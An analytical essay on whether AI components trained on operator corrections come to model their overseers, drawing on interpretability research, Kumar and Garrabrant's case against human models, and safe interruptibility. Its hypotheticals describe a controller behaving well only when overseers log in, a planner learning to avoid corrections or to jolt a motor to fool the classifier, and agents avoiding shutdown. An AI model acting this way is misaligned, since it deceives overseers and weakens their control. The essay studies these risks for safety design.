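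The essay's evidence suggests that small networks can be interpreted too. Cammarata trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, so one might respond to every kind of car, but they didn't combine unrelated things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects neurons not to combine unrelated things, but doesn't expect the same of the running record that passes information between layers. The memory of a recurrent valve classifier does a similar job, so it might be harder to read than the classifier's other units.

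For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures are rough and depend on where one sets the threshold. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons and tested whether another model could use them to predict when a neuron would fire. That model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

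*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is much easier to describe than the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a fact can still be readable when it is spread across many neurons.

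This approach would reveal less about the valve classifier because it outputs a single label. Whether a unit tracks duration or the operator's plans, its direct contribution can only make "correction" more or less likely. The engineer would have to rely on the inputs that activate each unit, and force traces are harder to interpret at a glance than pictures or sentences.

Critics of the neuron approach dispute both how interpretable neurons were counted and what was concluded from the count. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the apparent rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the 1.7% was for an older model, GPT-2 XL. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not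 be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's current estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they counted in one model raised its average prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each token. Among the Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest, which makes large models harder to interpret. But the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so a larger part of a small network may matter at once. Even if half of ADAPT's units mattered for every movement, that would be only 448 units.

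The unexplained units are a more serious problem for an engineer who wants to rule out a hidden model. If 2% to 4% of the poles in a network of 896 units were unexplained, that would be roughly 36 to 72 poles, more than enough to store a login bit or an estimate of the operator's patience. Switching off those units one at a time wouldn't rule out a hidden model, because a feature may have copies elsewhere. A small rise in average loss wouldn't rule one out either, because a model of the operator that matters in one push out of 1,000 barely affects the average.

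Nanda also objects, the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An engineer could test all 400,960 pairs of ADAPT's 896 units, and perhaps all 119 million triples, but not all 2⁸⁹⁶ possible combinations.

The strongest criticism for small networks comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies theoretical approaches to AI safety. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding even the networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ADAPT's policy has over 450,000 weights. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best language models (reported in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

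ARC's standard for an explanation requires much more than a description of every unit. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes that an explanation should let someone calculate a network's loss from its weights, without running it on examples, at least as accurately as they could by testing it with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet even for networks that find the second-largest number in a list.

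An engineer can find a duration feature in the valve classifier without meeting this standard. Ruling out a hidden model of the operator requires a standard at least as strict, because the explanation has to account for everything the network does. An explanation that estimates the average loss almost exactly could still omit a mechanism that matters in one push out of 10,000.

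## What such features do to the case for AI that knows nothing of people

Suppose the plant lets a domain-restricted AI run its whole process. Such a system is built to be very capable in one technical field and to know as little as possible about people. Its planner learned chemical engineering from simulated reactors and has never processed any human writing. Only the correction classifier learned from people's behaviour. How much of the case for keeping the planner ignorant of people remains if an engineer can't show that the classifier contains no model of the operators?

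Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) is the fullest statement of that case. They use "human models" to mean models of what people want or approve of, and models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. One of their examples is an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval, which is similar to a correction classifier. They don't regard their arguments as decisive, but they want more work on AI without human models, alongside the work that relies on them.

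### Six reasons to avoid human models

Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about the independence of audits. In their example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, including some outlandish ones, and its designs look good and come with supporting metrics and arguments. These results are better evidence if the AI knows only about transit than if it also knows what people approve of. An AI that knows both could produce a design that suits the auditors better than the city, and the auditors would have only their own judgement to detect this.

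Suppose, for example, that half of the AI's designs are good, and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the AI learns to present bad designs so well that the auditors approve 80% of them, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

Auditors can cause the same problem by rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI until they like the results. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect the effect to be weaker than that of optimisation inside the AI, which happens much more often. They compare an AI that contains a model of humans to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, so that a high score is weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

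Three more reasons concern bugs and poor security, and one of these is that an AI's values may be encoded incorrectly. If a mistake leaves an AI pursuing the wrong goal without limit, it is better for that goal to concern something abstract, such as puzzles, than something close to human preferences. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind when it fine-tuned the language model GPT-2. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of a second term in the training objective, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

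Manipulation is another reason to want AI that knows nothing of people. An AI with a good psychological model of people could use it to predict their mistakes, find loopholes they missed, or hide what it is doing. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so they fear that a small error could turn modelling into manipulation.

The last of these three is threats. If an AI accurately encodes our values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders can try to control it by threatening those values. Tobias Baumann, who has written on ways to defuse such threats, agreed in a comment that the risk is serious but didn't think it required a bug, since outsiders can threaten anyone with goals.

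Kumar and Garrabrant's remaining reasons apply only if an AI models people in great detail. One is "mind crime", Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings inside a computation. A detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally. Modelling people could also produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

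### What each kind of feature changes

The table shows how far each reason for keeping an AI ignorant of people would still hold if the correction classifier contained a source cue, a person variable or a predictive overseer model.

| Reason for ignorance | Source cue | Person variable | Predictive overseer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Survives | Mostly survives | Fails where the operators are the auditors |
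| Incorrectly encoded values | Survives | Mostly survives | Weaker, because a bug could invert a forecast of what operators want |
| Manipulation | Mostly survives, but a login shows when an overseer is present | Weaker, because the system can behave differently for different people | Mostly fails |
| Threats | Survives | Survives | Weaker only if the system also cares about what operators want |
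| Mind crime | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the model is extremely detailed |
| Unexpected agents | Survives | Survives | Slightly weaker |

Whether a predictive model of the overseer weakens an audit depends on what the auditors check. A forecast of when operators will push a lever contains almost no information about which reactor design a chemist would approve. But the operators' corrections are themselves an audit of how the controller runs the valve, and the model predicts those corrections. If it includes the fact that operators look at the tank only when an alarm sounds, a controller could keep the level just below the alarm threshold, and a day without corrections would no longer be good evidence that the level was right.

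A bug that inverts the signature check makes the controller resist every correction and yield to every surge. This is dangerous, but an operator will notice the first time they try to correct it. If the controller's reward includes a forecast of how operators will react, a similar inversion could make the controller seek the states that operators most want to avoid, much as GPT-2 came to produce the text that raters most disliked.

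Manipulation doesn't always require the strongest grade of feature. A controller could use the login bit, which is only a source cue, to behave well while an operator is logged in and run the valve harder while a contractor is logged in, though it couldn't use the bit to predict how an operator would respond to being misled.

### How much the labels can leak

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of people leak some information about them. A transit system serves human passengers, so it is hard to specify the task of designing one without describing them. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer. For the correction classifier, we can set an upper limit on how much information leaks through the labels.

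If 20% of pushes are corrections, the entropy of one label is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

10,000 labels carry at most about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, enough to store roughly 150 words of plain text. Let O stand for everything there is to know about the overseer, X for the sensor readings and Y for the labels. The conditional mutual information I(O; Y | X) measures what the labels add about the overseer beyond what the readings already reveal. It can't exceed H(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains about the labels once the readings are known, which is itself at most about 7,200 bits.

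The limit on how much information the labels can add is lower if the readings predict them well. With the first crew at the valve, knowing whether a push was long leaves about 0.36 bits of uncertainty about its label, so 10,000 labels add at most about 455 bytes. Another advantage of a signed channel is that, if a signature determines every label, a learner that already knows the rule gets nothing from further labels.

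But the sensor readings may reveal far more than the labels. If four sensors each take 50 16-bit readings a second, a two-second push produces 800 bytes of data. The records of 10,000 pushes take up 8 megabytes, nearly 9,000 times the ceiling for the labels. Most of this data reflects physics and noise, but some reflects how strong the operators are, how they hesitate and when they work. Training does little to make the classifier keep such facts unless they help it predict the labels, although it may retain some anyway, as the cooks who trained with a single partner did. A camera or a pretrained language model would add much more information.

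The engineer's decisions also leak information, but slowly. Each decision to accept or reject a tested version of the classifier adds at most one bit, so twenty rounds of rejection and repair add at most 20 bits. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that audits put less pressure on a system than its own training does.

Unfortunately, 900 bytes is enough for a useful model of the overseer. A model that predicts from ten yes-or-no circumstances whether the operator will step in needs at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, about a seventh of the ceiling. A single damaging fact needs even less. Five bits can record how many seconds an operator will keep pushing against resistance, as a number from 0 to 31. The bound can therefore rule out a detailed biography of the operator, but not a predictive overseer model. Because the labels are about when people exercise control, the few facts they leak may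 be the ones a system would need to evade it.

### Whether anyone can do without human models

Several people replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that a system without human models would be of little use or couldn't exist. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that it would be of little use. He reasoned that developers want very few of the things an AI could do, and each bit of information about their wishes halves the range of possibilities. The most useful systems will therefore be those that acquire the most bits and interpret them correctly, but a system that knows that much about what people want already understands people well. Shah thought that approaches such as confining an AI or penalising it for side effects seem to avoid human models only because they aim at safety rather than usefulness.

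The goal of leaving the valve where the operator wants it describes a person, unlike a limit on how far the valve opens. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even if an AI solved a problem that had nothing to do with people, such as proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, it isn't obvious how anyone would use the solution to bring about a better future.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could avoid human models altogether. Almost every concept we use to describe the world reflects human interests, though Kulveit offered quantum field theory as a possible exception. Even a supposedly neutral measure of side effects must treat some states of the world as equivalent, and its designers generally choose which ones according to what people value. Kulveit also suspected that pressure to reduce the total amount of human modelling would leave mostly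 the implicit kind, which is harder to understand. The correction classifier could be an example, because the plant removed people from the planner's training, so any remaining information about them is in a component everyone thinks of as a push detector.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that independence from people has no value in itself. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only the concepts of fundamental physics is the wrong one, and developers should return to the hazards that first worried them. This reply seems right to me for the valve, because a classifier that tracks a badge contains a trace of human arrangements, but none of the six hazards depends on that trace.

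Another commenter argued against the idea that modelling people is close to manipulating them, using the example of a police analyst who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The commenter's point was that nobody would cancel that project for fear that the model was close to being able to commit the perfect crime.

### What oversight teaches

In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave a different account of why modelling people is close to manipulating them. It rests mainly on what overseers can distinguish, and much less on the chance that a model of people will spontaneously turn into a manipulator. Garrabrant thought that with years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people, but saw no hope of telling whether it models people to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons.

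On this account, even an innocent person variable makes the system harder to monitor. If the planner is supposed to contain no features for people, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever it finds one. Once the designers allow one for recognising corrections, somebody has to judge what the system uses it for, which is much harder. Recognising corrections by a signature check doesn't create this problem.

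Shah and Garrabrant discussed iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which AI systems learn from people who break hard problems into easier ones. Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. Garrabrant replied that oversight also supplies information about people. Even if the problem is a differential equation, people oversee how the system solves it, and their oversight reflects what people are like.

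Shah accepted the point, saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, because a program can often check an answer, but feedback on the process will usually contain information about whoever gives it. Using admittedly made-up figures, Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% to a system for sales or marketing.

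Corrections at the valve are feedback on the process. A flow meter could measure the controller's results without recording anything about the operators, but a push records when one of them decided that something was wrong. If Shah's guess is even roughly right, learning from corrections adds proportionately most to systems that otherwise have almost no information about people.

Shah also expected ignorance to protect people only up to a point. A science AI somewhat more capable than humans probably couldn't turn on its developers successfully, because it would know too little about them. A vastly more capable one with its own goals might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly.

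### Hiding facts and hiding keys

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considered keeping an AI ignorant about people as a way to make it honest. An AI trained to answer questions may learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. If it knows little about people, predicting them is harder, and honest answers may be easier to learn.

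Christiano concluded that keeping an AI ignorant of people probably isn't a good approach. Some information seems bound to leak, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training an AI to answer questions also gives it enough information to infer how people understand the world, whatever else its developers hide. The labels could likewise let the valve classifier infer how the operators judge, since they are the one thing about that judgement that the engineer can't withhold from it.

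Christiano's broader objection is that this is "security through obscurity", because safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. If the plant's safety depends on the planner never discovering that operators check the gauge once an hour, one observant planner can defeat it. Cryptographers prefer to assume that an attacker knows how a lock works and to hide only the key. The plant can do the same by relying on a signature, which the planner couldn't forge even if it knew every operator's habits.

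It is also hard to measure whether the hiding has worked. The natural method, described in a comment under Christiano's post, is to train an adversary to extract facts about people from the AI's internal states, and to train the AI until the adversary fails. But if the adversary already contains those facts, its success doesn't show that they came from the AI. Ideally, developers would train copies of the AI in many worlds where people were different, and test whether the adversary could identify which world a given copy came from.

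A plant could try a small version of this, though nobody can do it for humanity. An engineer could train 20 copies of the planner, ten alongside each of two crews, and test whether a probe could predict from a new copy's activations which crew it had worked with. If the probe did no better than chance, that would suggest the planner had kept little information about how the crews differ. The planner could still have learned what the crews have in common, such as their habit of stepping in when the tank is nearly full.

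### Which part has to be ignorant

More recent arguments for narrow AI depend less on the AI knowing nothing about people. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends specialised models for work such as structural analysis, where a model could learn from validated physics simulations. Such a model can't handle questions outside its field, which makes it less likely to give confident wrong answers to them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) favours less complex models in many safety-critical settings, because engineers can analyse them more easily and design safeguards around them. A person variable in the valve classifier would only slightly weaken either argument.

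*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* also argues that no AI model is safe in isolation. Similarly, no model can be judged ignorant of people in isolation, because a planner that knows nothing about operators may be connected to components that know a good deal about them.

This matters for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is safe because it can't scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers don't share. DeepMind's paper had no system model, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and surrounding software. DeepMind also said the case covered internal deployment but didn't fully explain which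 teams would use the model, for what, and under what oversight.

An argument from ignorance is a type of argument from inability, in which the AI can't manipulate people because it doesn't know enough about them. At the plant, the argument would have to cover every route by which information about operators could reach the planner. The planner might have no features for people while the classifier's memory holds a record of the operators' habits over a whole shift, and that information could reach the planner through a shared log file.

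### One bit between classifier and planner

The most direct way to contain the classifier is to let it send the planner only one bit for each push, indicating whether to yield or resist. The planner then never receives the force readings, the logins or the classifier's activations. The engineer should also train the two networks separately, because joint training would let the planner's weights adapt to details of the classifier that the bit doesn't convey. The classifier also shouldn't report its confidence, since a score with 256 levels could carry up to eight bits.

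The bit carries at most 0.72 bits of information per push, for the same reason the labels do. At 1,000 pushes a day, the planner receives at most about 90 bytes daily. But after ten days it could have received as much information as 10,000 training labels contain, and unlike the classifier, it can choose actions and see how the bit changes.

Suppose the planner keeps learning after installation, and its reward falls whenever it has to yield to a correction. It can increase the flow by opening the valve in one large movement or in many small steps. Operators correct it 30% of the time when it uses one large movement and 5% of the time when it uses small steps. After 50 attempts with each method, it will typically have been corrected about 15 times for large movements and two or three times for small steps, so it will come to prefer small steps. It has learned part of what a model of the overseer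 would predict, though it has no concept of an operator.

Gradual movements are desirable if the operators object to large ones because of the strain on the pipes. But perhaps the operators just don't notice gradual movements. The planner's reward is the same in either case, so training can't distinguish a planner that avoids mistakes from one that avoids attention. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites two experimental studies in which optimising against human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

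The planner could also learn to interfere with the classifier, whose inputs include the motor's torque. If a short jolt of the motor makes a correction look like a disturbance, the planner can continue its plan, and its reward will reinforce the jolt. An engineer can prevent this form of interference by withholding the torque from the classifier. A clutch that disconnects the motor whenever the bit is set to "yield" would stop the planner from ignoring the bit, but the planner could still observe how the flow changed.

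Stopping the planner's training after installation removes much, but not all, of the danger, because a planner with a recurrent memory can still adapt within a shift without changing its weights. The cooks did this when their partners changed halfway through an episode.

In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that anyone trying to keep an AI from thinking about people should probably also keep it from thinking about agents in general. An AI might act against whoever runs it without knowing they are human. The planner that prefers small steps needs to know even less, because it only has to learn which actions are followed by a bit that lowers its reward.

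### Interruptions that don't affect what the agent learns

The planner avoids the bit because yielding lowers its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how to remove this incentive without modelling anyone. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets nothing. These interruptions cut the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

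Their solution has two parts. First, they make the interruption a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, so that it isn't part of the task. When someone presses a red button, or the agent receives a digitally signed message, it follows a separate interruption policy with probability θ. Otherwise it follows its ordinary policy.

The agent must also learn in a way that disregards interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it tends towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Their small example shows that an agent that takes interruptions into account can fail this test. In one state, where nobody can interrupt it, the agent earns 0.9 at every step. In another, it earns 1 at every step, or 0 when someone interrupts it. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so staying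 in the first state is worth 1.8 in total (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on). Moving to the second would be worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed more than half the time. An agent that maximises its reward under interruption therefore stays in the first state.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, avoids this mistake. After each action, it updates its estimate of the action's value to

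reward + γ × (value of the best action available next),

where γ is the discount, here one half. It uses the best next action even if an interruption then forces the agent to take a worse one. In the example, it values moving at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying put for one step at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, however often people interrupt. The zero reward counts only against the forced action. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions distort what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change fixes this.

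Either a signature check or the correction classifier could trigger the interruption at the valve. The controller would then switch to a yielding policy, and Q-learning would attribute any lost production to yielding, not to the valve setting that made the operator step in. In the long run, the controller would have no incentive to learn what prompts corrections, even if the classifier contained a detailed model of the operators.

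This protection covers only the corrections that the classifier recognises. The controller learns from a missed correction as it would from any other event in the plant. The duration rule missed 20 corrections in every 200, so the controller would still have many to learn from.

The proof also requires interruptions to fail occasionally, so that the agent can keep exploring. One suitable schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. After 100 visits the button works at least 90% of the time in that state, and after 10,000 visits at least 99%. A plant could hardly accept an emergency stop that fails one press in ten, so it would have to either do this training in simulation or let the controller learn the best policy without interruptions and add the button afterwards. With the second option, the controller couldn't keep adapting to the plant with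 the same guarantee.

MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the work as a new angle on corrigibility, an AI's cooperation with attempts to correct it. Safe interruptibility achieves only part of that cooperation. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. A correction also teaches it nothing about what the operator wanted, so it may return to the same valve setting as soon as the interruption ends.

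An AI that reasoned about its overseer could sometimes do better than one that simply obeyed, but it would also have reasons to resist. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study an AI that knows things the human doesn't. They find that even if the two share the same goals and the human is perfectly rational, the AI's best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown. Such a controller might resist an operator who had misread a gauge. To do so safely, it would need a predictive model of the overseer to work out what the operator knows. A safely interruptible controller needs no such model, but it yields to the operator even when the operator is mistaken.

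A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post gave a statistical reason to combine measures of this kind with others. Suppose any one of three safety measures can prevent an accident, and each works 60% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all fail together, that probability is 60%. An interruptible planner may fail because its button breaks or because it hasn't finished learning, and neither depends much on whether the correction classifier models its overseers.
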